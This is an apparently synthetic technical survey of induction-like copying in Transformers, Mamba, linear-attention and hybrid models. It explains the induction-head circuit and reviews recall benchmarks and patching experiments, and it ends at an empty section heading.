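# Induction-like copying in state-space, linear-attention and hybrid sequence models

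## What an induction head does, and what changes without softmax attention

Induction-like copying means continuing a text by repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts. Copying is often useful because when a surname comes back two pages later, a program reuses a variable, or a contract repeats a defined term, the best guess for the next token is whatever came next the last time. In Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, researchers have traced this behaviour to attention heads in two different layers that work together. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

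Attention takes a lot of memory and compute because a Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and goes through all of it at each step. A range of newer models replace attention, in all or most layers, with a fixed-size memory that each token updates. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), the paper on the best-known of these models, describes the difference as one of compression. Attention does not compress the context, while a recurrent model is limited by how well its memory summarizes it. Copying strains that summary more directly than most tasks do, because the model must reproduce an exact token and cannot know in advance which one. This is why researchers are interested in whether these models learn a counterpart of the induction head.

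### The circuit on a four-token text

Take the text A B C A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. The model should predict B.

A Transformer holds one vector for each position in the text, and each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. At every position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, and collects the values from the positions that match well. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that these are two separable operations, with queries and keys determining which position a head reads from and values determining what it moves.

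A single ordinary attention head cannot copy B as the next token after A B C A. Its query at the fourth position can encode A, but that query matches the key at the first position, which also holds A. The head needs to attend to B, one position later, but B's key contains no information about the token before it. The induction circuit solves this with two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head writes information about each token into the next position, so B's position now also encodes A. In the later layer, the induction head builds its keys from this information. Its query for A at the fourth position now matches the key at B's position, and the head copies B from there into the prediction.

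Elhage and colleagues worked this out by analyzing a two-layer attention-only Transformer, which lacks the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) that ordinary models put between attention layers. Their hardest test was a sequence of uniformly random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copy. One-layer models had no such heads, only a cruder kind of copying that makes a token more likely if it occurred earlier and learned statistics make it plausible now, regardless of what it followed earlier.

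The previous-token step does not strictly need an attention head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, built a "smeared key" Transformer in which each head blends the key at position $j$ with the key one position back:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models improved sharply at using their context, which plain one-layer models never did. Many recurrent models do a similar blend with a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it.

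Transformers can also produce the same behaviour with a different mechanism. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that work by position. An earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position into the current token, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The term "induction head" therefore covers more than one circuit even in transformers.

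### How strong the evidence is

For large models, where reading the circuit off the weights is impractical, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of that following token (copying). They also argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning in Transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as how much lower the model's prediction loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

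They followed 34 Transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit of prediction loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. They also had causal evidence for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gap. The result was somewhat weaker in small models with MLPs. They ran no removals on the full-scale models and graded that evidence as correlational. They also acknowledged a confound, since the window might be when a model learns to make layers work together in general, with induction heads as only one product.

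Later work ran the missing experiments on larger models and found good support for the narrow claim but mixed support for the broad one. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small share of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance on synthetic token sequences when their induction heads were removed, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model fell sharply but stayed above chance.

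Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, dispute the role of induction heads in few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with "function-vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, across 12 models. The two kinds barely overlap, but heads of one kind also tend to score high on the measure for the other. When they kept the heads that ranked near the top on both measures, removing the other induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy. On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth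 and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three further models, and adds that the damage from removing induction heads grows with position in the text. The broad claim about in-context learning therefore looks overstated, at least for few-shot tasks, but these results still support the claims that induction heads repeat earlier material and that prediction late in a long text depends on them.

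### Taking out the softmax

The induction head's search runs through a formula, and the formula is what recurrent models change. Number the positions from 1, and write $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ for the query, key and value at position $t$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output of softmax attention is a weighted sum over all tokens so far:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\; v_i$$

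The dot product $q_t^\top k_i$ measures how well the query matches key $i$. The exponential and the division together are the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Because each query enters the exponential together with each key, the model cannot add up the terms in advance. It has to keep every key and value vector in the KV cache, which grows with the text.

Now drop the softmax and let the raw scores serve as weights. What remains is a sum of terms $(q_t^\top k_i)\,v_i$. The score is a single number, so each term equals $(k_i v_i^\top)^\top q_t$, where $k_i v_i^\top$ is a matrix that depends on token $i$ alone. The query then comes out of the sum:

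$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i v_i^\top\Big)^{\!\top} q_t = S_t^\top q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) give a simplified version of the derivation in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, where the matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state. Each token adds one matrix to this state, and the model can then discard the token's key and value. Each query reads from the state with one multiplication.

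The original version, in *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), also passes queries and keys through a function $\phi$ that keeps the scores positive, and carries a second running sum, of the $\phi(k_i)$, to normalise the weights. In principle, some $\phi$ could reproduce the softmax exactly, but its output vectors would need infinitely many entries, so in practice linear attention is a different operation from softmax attention.

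$S_t$ takes less memory than a KV cache when the text is long. With vectors of 64 entries, a common size for one head, $S_t$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries whatever the length of the text. The KV cache for the same head stores 128 numbers per token, so it holds 4,096 numbers after 32 tokens and about 2.1 million after 16,384.

On A B C A the recurrence does the induction head's job only if something has already paired the tokens. Suppose that the key at each position encodes the previous token, as a previous-token head would arrange, and write $e_A$ for the vector that encodes A. The second position then adds $e_A v_B^\top$ to the state, the third adds $e_B v_C^\top$ and the fourth $e_C v_A^\top$. Leaving aside the first position, which has no predecessor, reading the state with the query $e_A$ gives

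$$S_4^\top e_A = (e_A^\top e_A)\,v_B + (e_B^\top e_A)\,v_C + (e_C^\top e_A)\,v_A$$

If the three vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly $v_B$. If they overlap, the result also includes some of the other values. This happens much less with softmax attention, because the exponential exaggerates differences between scores. A matching score of 8 against a stray score of 2 is a ratio of 4 to 1 in linear attention and about 400 to 1 after the exponential. If each key encodes its own token instead of the previous one, the query for A matches the first position and returns A. Removing the softmax therefore changes how a model stores and reads back pairs, but the model still has to form them.

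### The families of models

State-space models (SSMs) update a fixed-size state with a linear recurrence. In S4 the update is $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, with output $y_t = C h_t$, where $x_t$ is the input and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay the same at every step. H3 puts an S4 layer between two multiplicative gates and adds a short convolution. Mamba makes $B$, $C$ and the step size that governs $A$ depend on the current input, which lets the layer store one token and skip the next. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which reduces $A$ to a single number per step to make a much larger state practical.

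In S4, a past token's weight depends only on how far back it is. The layer is therefore equivalent to a convolution, which slides a fixed filter over the text. Hyena keeps the layout of H3 but replaces the S4 layer with a direct convolution, whose long filter gets its coefficients from a small neural network. Gu and Dao argued that Mamba should be input-dependent because fixed filters handle copying poorly when the distance between the original and the copy varies, as it does in any real text.

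Several models build on linear attention. Based, from Simran Arora and colleagues, alternates linear attention layers with short convolutions. Gated linear attention shrinks the old state by an input-dependent factor before adding to it. DeltaNet updates its state with the delta rule, which replaces what is stored under a key vector instead of adding to it. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention combine that rule with a gate. RWKV is a recurrent network that derives from another approximation to attention, and Gu and Dao describe its main operation as the ratio of two SSMs. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some softmax-attention layers, and only the softmax-attention layers need a growing KV cache.

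### Reading Mamba as attention

An SSM has no obvious heads and no attention pattern to look at, so for a while the methods that had exposed the induction head had nothing to work on. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, supplied a substitute by writing out Mamba's recurrence step by step. Start from an empty state and substitute each update into the next, and the output at position $i$ becomes a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point:

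$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big)B_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form a matrix with one row and one column per token, like an attention pattern. $C_i$ acts as the query and $B_j$ as the key. The product of the $A$ terms between them has no counterpart in softmax attention and measures how much of token $j$'s contribution remains after the intervening steps. In the sequence A B C A, the influence of the second position on the fourth is $C_4 A_4 A_3 B_2$.

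On this view, the number of heads in Mamba depends on how one counts them. Each channel (each coordinate of the layer's input) runs its own recurrence and so has its own matrix. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a similar Transformer with 3 heads per layer, and the difference is even larger if one counts the coordinates of the state separately. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) describes the same layer as single-head linear attention with input and forget gates and no normalisation. The two descriptions are compatible because all channels share the same $B$ and $C$ projections and differ only in step size and decay, so their matrices are variations on one pattern of queries and keys.

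Mamba-2 makes the correspondence tidier. Its channels come in groups of typically 64 or 128 that share one matrix, which Dao and Gu call heads by analogy with attention, and the whole layer takes the form

$$Y = (L \circ QK^\top)\,V, \qquad L_{ij} = a_i\,a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1} \ \text{ for } i \ge j$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The $a$'s are decay factors between 0 and 1, and $L$ is zero for later tokens. When every $a$ is 1, the formula is plain linear attention. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of the links between control theory and language models, gives the same identity as the standard account of how SSMs and attention relate.

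These matrices need more careful interpretation than a Transformer's attention patterns. Their entries can be negative and their rows do not sum to one. In Mamba, they also describe only the recurrence, whose input has already passed through a short convolution. A large weight from the fourth position to the second could therefore reflect a match with B itself, or with the trace of A that the convolution mixed into B's position. The matrix alone cannot distinguish these two cases, and that distinction is most of what one wants to know about copying.

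### Interventions, and what counts as an analogue

The simplest way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means removing or zeroing it and observing how the output changes. Setting activations to zero can put a network in states that never occurred in training, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, so many studies substitute an average activation or one from another input. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) silences the 2% of heads in each layer that score highest on copying and, as a control, compares the resulting loss with that from silencing the same number of random heads. Ablation can still understate a component's importance, because other heads sometimes compensate for part of its absence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite one measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

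Activation patching is a more precise way to test whether an internal activation causes the output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, say A B C A and X B C A, and replaces a chosen activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. Copying from the intact run (A B C A) into the corrupted one (X B C A) shows whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the opposite direction shows whether it is necessary.

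Restoring a component's output and corrupting it can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" into the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. When the corrupted input replaces both words, restoring only the head's output doesn't recover the prediction, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the same output in the intact run breaks the prediction. Copying circuits also need several parts to be right at once, so a single failed restoration is weak evidence that the component isn't involved. The choice of corruption and measure can also change the conclusion, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in decoder-only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

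To have a functional analogue of the induction head, a recurrent model must pair a token with its successor, later find that pair by content, and copy the successor into its prediction. Intervening on each of these steps must also change the output. The model must find the pair by content because a filter that always repeats the token three positions before the predicted one also outputs B after A B C A, but fails when the spacing changes. Interventions are needed because several mechanisms can produce high accuracy on a copying task. The criterion does not require two layers, attention, or a record of A at B's position.

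Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used patching to compare architectures. They trained small models on associative recall, a task that lists key-value pairs, then gives one key and asks for its value. Below, "cue" means the key token and "answer" means the value token, to avoid confusion with key and value vectors. They corrupted the cue in the list, then restored the intact activation between the first and second layers at one position at a time. In an attention model of width 64 with 32 pairs to store, the probability of the correct answer was 99.9% on intact input and 5.5% after corruption. Restoring the activation at the answer token brought the probability back to 99.9%, while restoring it at the cue or the final query left the probability at 4.3% and 6.4%, respectively. So by the end of the first layer, the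 answer's position carried the record of the cue, as the account of the induction head predicts.

A Mamba model of the same width behaved differently. Restoring the query position fully recovered its probability of 79.4%, while restoring the answer token recovered almost none of it. Aryaman Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval, meaning that a single layer moves the answer to the query position without a pair first becoming visible at the answer token. Patching between layers cannot show whether that layer forms a pair internally, in its short convolution or recurrent state. Testing this requires intervening inside the layer.

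## Copying and recall tests, and what each one measures

Researchers usually compare architectures on small artificial tasks before they look inside the models. Many papers present these tasks as tests of induction or recall, and some use the same name for different tasks. The tasks differ widely in how much memory they require. The easiest require a model to carry one token through the text, while the hardest require it to keep everything it has read, because the part it needs is specified only at the end. For a model with a fixed-size state, a good score on the hardest tasks is therefore much stronger evidence of good recall than a good score on the easiest.

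The tests below are ordered roughly by how much memory they require, from least to most. One way to compare them is to count the bits a model must have stored when the question arrives. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens takes $\log_2 V$ bits, or about 4.7 bits for a letter of the alphabet.

### The induction task with a fixed trigger

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced H3, used a task called "induction head". The input is a random sequence in which one special token occurs twice, the second time at the end. For example, if the special token is # and the input is c f a # b g e d a #, the model should answer b, the token that followed # the first time. The sequences had 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 20. Two-layer attention and H3 models both scored 100%. S4D, a version of S4 with a diagonal matrix $A$, scored 35.6%, and Gated State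 Spaces, another early SSM, scored 6.8%. Guessing gives 5%.

The task resembles the A B C A example, but the trigger is the same token in every sequence, so a model can learn during training that only # matters. It needs a rule such as "if the previous token was #, store this one; otherwise leave the memory alone", and four or five bits to hold the stored token. It never has to compare an arbitrary token with the tokens before it. The memory required does not depend on the length of the text, provided the stored token does not fade.

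The task mainly measures whether a model can select which token to store. S4D scores poorly despite having far more than five bits of memory because, like S4, it applies a fixed filter, while the position of the trigger varies from one sequence to the next. The gates in H3 let it store a token only when that token follows the trigger.

Gu and Dao used a longer version to test Mamba. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Mamba, with 74,000 parameters, had perfect accuracy at every length, up to about 4,000 times the training length. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. The table gives accuracy in percent at six of the lengths. Guessing gives about 6%. xPos is a positional encoding designed to help models handle texts longer than those they trained on.

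| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Attention with xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.0 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Attention with RoPE | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 8.6 | 5.5 | out of memory |

How impressive the top row is depends on how Gu and Dao built the sequences. In their example, a model that has seen "Harry Potter" should predict "Potter" at the next "Harry", which suggests that any repeated token can be the cue. However, they also call their data comparable to the H3 task, which has one fixed trigger. The sequence length and vocabulary size also suggest a fixed trigger. In 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 16, each token occurs about 16 times with various successors, so "the token that came next" has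 no single answer unless they reserve one token as the trigger. With a fixed trigger, the model has to remember at most 4 bits, whether the text has 64 tokens or a million.

If instead any token could be the cue and the right answer were its most recent successor, a model could keep a list of the latest successor of each of the 16 tokens, which takes 64 bits at any sequence length. On either reading, the million-token result shows that Mamba can preserve a small amount of information through a very long run of distractors, which fixed filters cannot do. But it is almost no evidence of how much Mamba can recall. The attention models' low scores do not measure capacity either. Attention keeps every token until the hardware runs out of memory, so its collapse at 1,024 tokens more likely reflects trouble with positions that did not occur in training.

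*Flash STU* (2024), a paper on a convolutional alternative to attention, uses an even easier task under the same name. One token follows a special flag, and every other position holds the same blank token. The answer is nearly always the only token that is neither flag nor blank, so a model can find it without using the flag. The convolutional layer beat attention on this task but did worse on associative recall.

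Using fixed trigger tokens also changes what a Transformer learns. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) trained small Transformers on random sequences in which each token depended only on the one before it, except after a few trigger tokens. Each trigger was followed by the same token throughout a sequence, but that token was chosen anew for each sequence. The induction head became active only on the triggers when they were the same tokens throughout training, but on every repeated token when the triggers varied from sequence to sequence. An architecture that can learn general lookup may therefore learn a narrower mechanism if the task allows it.

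### Associative recall with one query

In associative recall, the query comes after the list of pairs. In A 2 C 4 B 3 D 1 A, the final A is the query and the answer is 2. The query could also have been B, C or D, so the model has to store all four pairs.

Recall tests were still small in 2022. Fu and colleagues used sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10. Attention scored 100%, H3 99.8%, S4D 86.0% and Gated State Spaces 78.0%. Guessing would score 25%. If there are four cues and four possible answers, a complete record takes two bits per cue, or 8 bits in total.

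Fu and colleagues also worked out by hand how one H3 layer can solve such a task. Their construction has four heads, one for each cue. The head for A uses a one-step delay to access the previous token, and adds the current token to a running sum only if the previous one was A. When A arrives at the end as the query, it opens only this head, and the running sum gives the answer. The construction proves that the layer can express a solution, but not that trained H3 models use it. It also works only because the possible cues are few and known in advance, and a vocabulary of thousands would need thousands of heads.

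The task can be hard even with a single query. Aryaman Arora and colleagues also ask for only one answer, but they list 32 pairs and draw the tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Many models that score well on the small version fail this one. H3, for example, never gave the correct answer more than 1.8% probability at widths from 16 to 256.

### Many queries: MQAR

By 2023, gated convolutions, which combine long fixed filters with multiplicative gates, could solve the small recall task almost perfectly but still predicted real text less well than attention. *Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this discrepancy to the test. Each sequence had one query, always at the same position, and the vocabulary was smaller than the model's width, with fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires several recalls at irregular positions, with a vocabulary much larger than the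 width.

Their replacement, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), tests recall for many cues in one sequence. In their example, the model reads A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and then answers A ? C ? F ? E ? B ? with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Formally, MQAR applies the induction head's rule at every position. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) points out that the task reduces to ordinary associative recall when a sequence tests only one pair.

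Extra queries make it harder to succeed with a partial solution, but they don't by themselves require more memory, because a model given one unpredictable query at the end already has to store every pair. In the example above, if each question mark takes up one position, the distance from a query back to its earlier occurrence is 10 tokens for A, 8 for C, F and E, and 16 for B. Attention can find a match at any distance. A fixed filter has to cover all these distances at once, so it also picks up tokens unrelated to the query. Simran Arora and colleagues found that trained gated convolutions seem to learn approximate solutions that cover only some of the distances.

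*Zoology* measures how wide a model must be to solve multi-query associative recall, where width is the number of entries in the vector at each position. It tested two-layer models with a vocabulary of 8,192 on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, keeping the best of four learning rates for each. Attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. H3, Hyena, RWKV and BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution introduced in the paper, passed 90% accuracy only when the width was at least as large as the number of tokens.

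The experimenters tested whether the fixed filters were responsible by giving BaseConv a filter that depends on the input. This filter compares tokens in the text and puts its weight at the distances where they match. When they programmed the comparison directly, the width the model needed stayed almost constant as the sequences grew. The improvement was smaller when the model had to make the comparison with learned vectors. The programmed version shows what the fixed filters lacked, but it is not a practical language model because it is hard to stop such filters from looking ahead in the text.

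### Recall hits in real text

A synthetic test is useful only if it captures something that matters in ordinary prediction, so Simran Arora and colleagues looked for the same skill in the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The Pile has no labels showing which tokens require recall. They therefore counted a token as a recall hit if it completes a bigram (a pair of consecutive tokens) that already occurred in the same text and occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. If "Tim Rice" appears twice in an article, the second "Rice" is a hit. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict from general knowledge of English.

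Recall hits made up 6.4% of tokens. The gated convolutions did much worse than attention on these tokens and about as well on the others. The table gives perplexity for models of roughly 350 to 360 million parameters, all trained on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

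| Model | All tokens | Recall hits | Other tokens | Share of gap from hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98.2% |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 65.8% |
| Long convolution, no gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 | 40.5% |

The last column comes from weighting the difference on hits by how often hits occur:

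$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta \log \phi_{\text{hits}} \cdot |T_{\text{hits}}|}{\Delta \log \phi \cdot |T|}$$

Here $\phi$ is perplexity, $\Delta$ is the difference between a model and attention, and $|T|$ is the number of tokens. On average, recall hits accounted for 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention. RWKV slightly outperformed attention on the other tokens, so its entire deficit came from the hits. The convolution without gates did worse than attention on both hits and other tokens, so hits account for less than half of its deficit.

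The weakness persisted in larger models. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on the hits, compared with 2.41 for an attention model with 70 million. On a partly synthetic recall test of open models with up to 7 billion parameters, RWKV's performance fell sharply as the number of queries grew, while the performance of attention models remained steady.

These comparisons show that the deficit is concentrated on repeated bigrams, but such tokens could be hard for reasons other than lookup. An experiment with selective attention provides evidence against this. Simran Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to BaseConv and let attention act only at tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. At about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on recall hits. When attention acted at random positions instead, perplexity on the hits rose slightly,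 from 5.98 to 6.17. The improvement therefore came from attention at positions where lookup is possible.

The measure is still rough. It counts only exact repeats, so it misses cases where a text introduces someone as "the senator" and later uses her name. A model can also do better on hits without finding the earlier pair. If it raises the probability of every word the text has already used, "Rice" becomes more likely after "Tim", but also after every other word. A recall hit therefore marks a place where lookup would help, but doesn't show whether the model did it. Researchers were still using the measure in 2026, for questions covered in a later section.

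### N-gram lookup, with the query last or first

The remaining tests come from *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), which compares Transformers with Mamba and the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. The models trained from scratch had about 160 million parameters, except the LSTM, which had about 40 million because larger ones were hard to train. The data consisted of random letters.

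In n-gram lookup, the model is given a short sequence of tokens (an n-gram) and has to produce the tokens that followed it in a longer text. Jelassi and colleagues ran the task in two orders. In the suffix-key version, the n-gram comes after the text, as in g h q k c r | q k, where the answer is c r. The prefix-key version puts the n-gram first, as in q k | g h q k c r, and has the same answer.

Recall is much harder for a recurrent model when the query comes after the text than when it comes before, though the two are equally hard for a person who can see the page. If the query comes last, the model must store the whole text because any part of it could be queried. This takes about 470 bits for 100 random letters. If the query comes first, the model can keep it in its state, compare it with each stretch of text as it arrives, and store only the letters after the match. A few dozen bits are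 enough for a short query and answer.

The models trained on texts of at most 30 letters. On the suffix-key version, Transformers lost relatively little accuracy as the text grew to 100 letters, while the recurrent models did poorly on anything longer than their training texts. On the prefix-key version, the recurrent models generalised perfectly. They beat Transformers that used two common ways of handling position, but not the best Transformer in the comparison.

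This pair of tests is among the most informative in the literature because both require the same skill, matching a cue and copying its successor. The recurrent models evidently had that skill, but they fell short when they had to store material before the query showed whether it would be needed. The fixed-trigger task is an extreme case of the prefix-key version, because the model receives the query during training, long before the text begins.

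### Copying whole strings

In full string copying, the model reads a random string and a separator, then has to repeat the string from the beginning. Given g h q k c r |, it should produce g h q k c r. The model needs every letter, which is about 1,400 bits for a 300-letter string.

Jelassi and colleagues first measured how much training models need to learn to copy strings. The recurrent models needed more than Transformers, and the gap grew with string length. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba, the best of the recurrent models, needed about 10 times as many examples as the Transformers, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as many. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many, and the LSTM did not learn the task within the training budget.

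The main measure counts a copy as correct only if every letter is right, which exaggerates sudden changes. A model that gets each letter right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would copy a 300-letter string perfectly only about 5% of the time. With individual letters scored instead, Mamba's learning curve rose gradually, but the large difference in the number of training examples needed remained.

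They then trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters, until all were perfect at those lengths, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training lengths. The Transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually, at a rate that depended on their positional encoding.

The fixed size of Mamba's state does not seem to explain its failure here. A string of 60 random letters takes less than 300 bits, and the model's recurrent state held at least 786,000 numbers (24 layers, each with at least 1,024 channels of 32 entries). Jelassi and colleagues proved that any fixed-size state must fail once the string is long enough, but that limit lies far beyond 60 letters. They acknowledge that a model may have room for a text and still not learn to use that room. Mamba's copying was evidently tied to the lengths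 it had seen in training, whereas on the fixed-trigger task the same architecture had generalised from 256 tokens to a million.

There are two obvious ways the Transformer could have copied the string. It could keep count of its position and output the 17th letter after the 16th, or it could find the last few letters it has written in the original and output the letter that follows them. The second method is the induction head's rule with a longer cue. A single letter would be a poor cue because each letter occurs about 11 times in a random string of 300. Jelassi and colleagues derive a bound showing that the chance of such a string containing the same four-letter sequence twice is below 20%, and for five letters it is below 1%.

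Jelassi and colleagues tested whether a model copies by counting positions or by looking up the last few letters. They took random strings and overwrote one n-gram with a copy of another from the same string, so that the same letters usually led to different continuations. A model that looks up the last few letters would find two matches and could continue from the wrong one, while a model that counts positions would not be affected. The Transformer they tested, which used the Hard-ALiBi positional encoding, kept roughly the same accuracy with duplicates of up to four letters but began to fail with duplicates of five or more. Its accuracy on ordinary strings also matched that of an ideal program that looks up the last five letters. These results are good evidence for n-gram lookup, but they are only behavioural and do not identify the heads involved. Jelassi and colleagues ran the duplicate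 test only on the Transformer, so it does not show how Mamba copies within its training lengths.

### Phone books and natural text

The last group of tests applies the same idea to pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models of similar size, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families date from 2023, were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity, which made them the better language models by the usual measure.

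In the phone-book test, the prompt contains a list of lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", two worked examples, and a question about one name. A ten-digit number takes up to 33 bits, so the numbers in 70 entries take up to 2,300 bits, and the model has to keep the names as well. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) was more accurate than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion).

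Copying passages of web text gave a similar result. The prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. The smallest Pythia far outperformed the largest Mamba. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so a model might reconstruct some of it from a compressed memory. Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words to make the text less predictable. Both families got worse, Mamba more so, and even the largest Mamba scored zero on passages of 300 tokens. On strings of random letters, where knowledge of English is useless, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters was almost perfect and the Mamba models did badly.

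The difference also appeared on SQuAD, a more realistic test of answering questions about passages of text. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba's score fell faster as passages grew longer. The effect was milder than on the phone books, presumably because answering a question about a passage seldom requires an exact record of everything in it.

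The results fit well with the finding about recall hits. If only one token in sixteen depends on exact recall, a model can predict those tokens poorly and still have a good average, so perplexity over all tokens is a poor measure of whether a model can copy.

### What a high score shows about mechanism

The fixed-trigger task barely tests the pairing and lookup that a functional analogue of the induction head must perform. A model can pass by recognising one familiar token and retaining the token that follows, so it never has to handle a query it could not anticipate. Mamba's perfect score is therefore only weak evidence of an induction-like mechanism. Associative recall with a handful of cues is a better test because the query is unpredictable, but a model can still pass by reserving a place for each possible cue, as the hand-built H3 layer does.

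A high score on MQAR with thousands of possible tokens is much stronger evidence. There are too many cues for each to have its own head, and the distances vary too much for a simple fixed filter, so a successful model must somehow pair tokens and retrieve them by content. We can't tell from the score where in the network the pairing happens. MQAR also places each answer directly after its cue, so a mechanism that looks back exactly one token can form all the pairs. Aryaman Arora and colleagues removed this regularity in their Associative Treecall task.

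Patching experiments on ordinary associative recall show that models can solve the same task accurately through different mechanisms. At width 128, Based gave the correct answer 98.9% probability and Mamba 88.7%, so both had largely learned the task. When the cue was corrupted, restoring the answer token brought Based back to 98.9% but left Mamba at 4.5%. In this respect Based, unlike Mamba, works like the attention model.

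Two Mamba models with similar scores can also retrieve the answer in different layers. In the width-64 model described earlier, the first layer did the retrieval. A width-32 model gave the correct answer a similar probability, 74.4%, but restoring the cue token brought back nearly all of that probability, which means the second layer did the retrieval.

String copying and phone-book lookup demand the most memory, but a high score on them is not necessarily stronger evidence of induction. Up to the lengths seen in training, a model might copy a string by tracking position rather than matching content. Longer strings and planted duplicates help distinguish the two methods. The phone-book test does require the model to find a name by content, but it also requires understanding the question and producing ten digits in order. A model that fails could have lost the entry, failed to find it, or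 found it but got a digit wrong, and accuracy is the same in all three cases.

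## Pairing a token with its predecessor: short convolutions in place of the previous-token head

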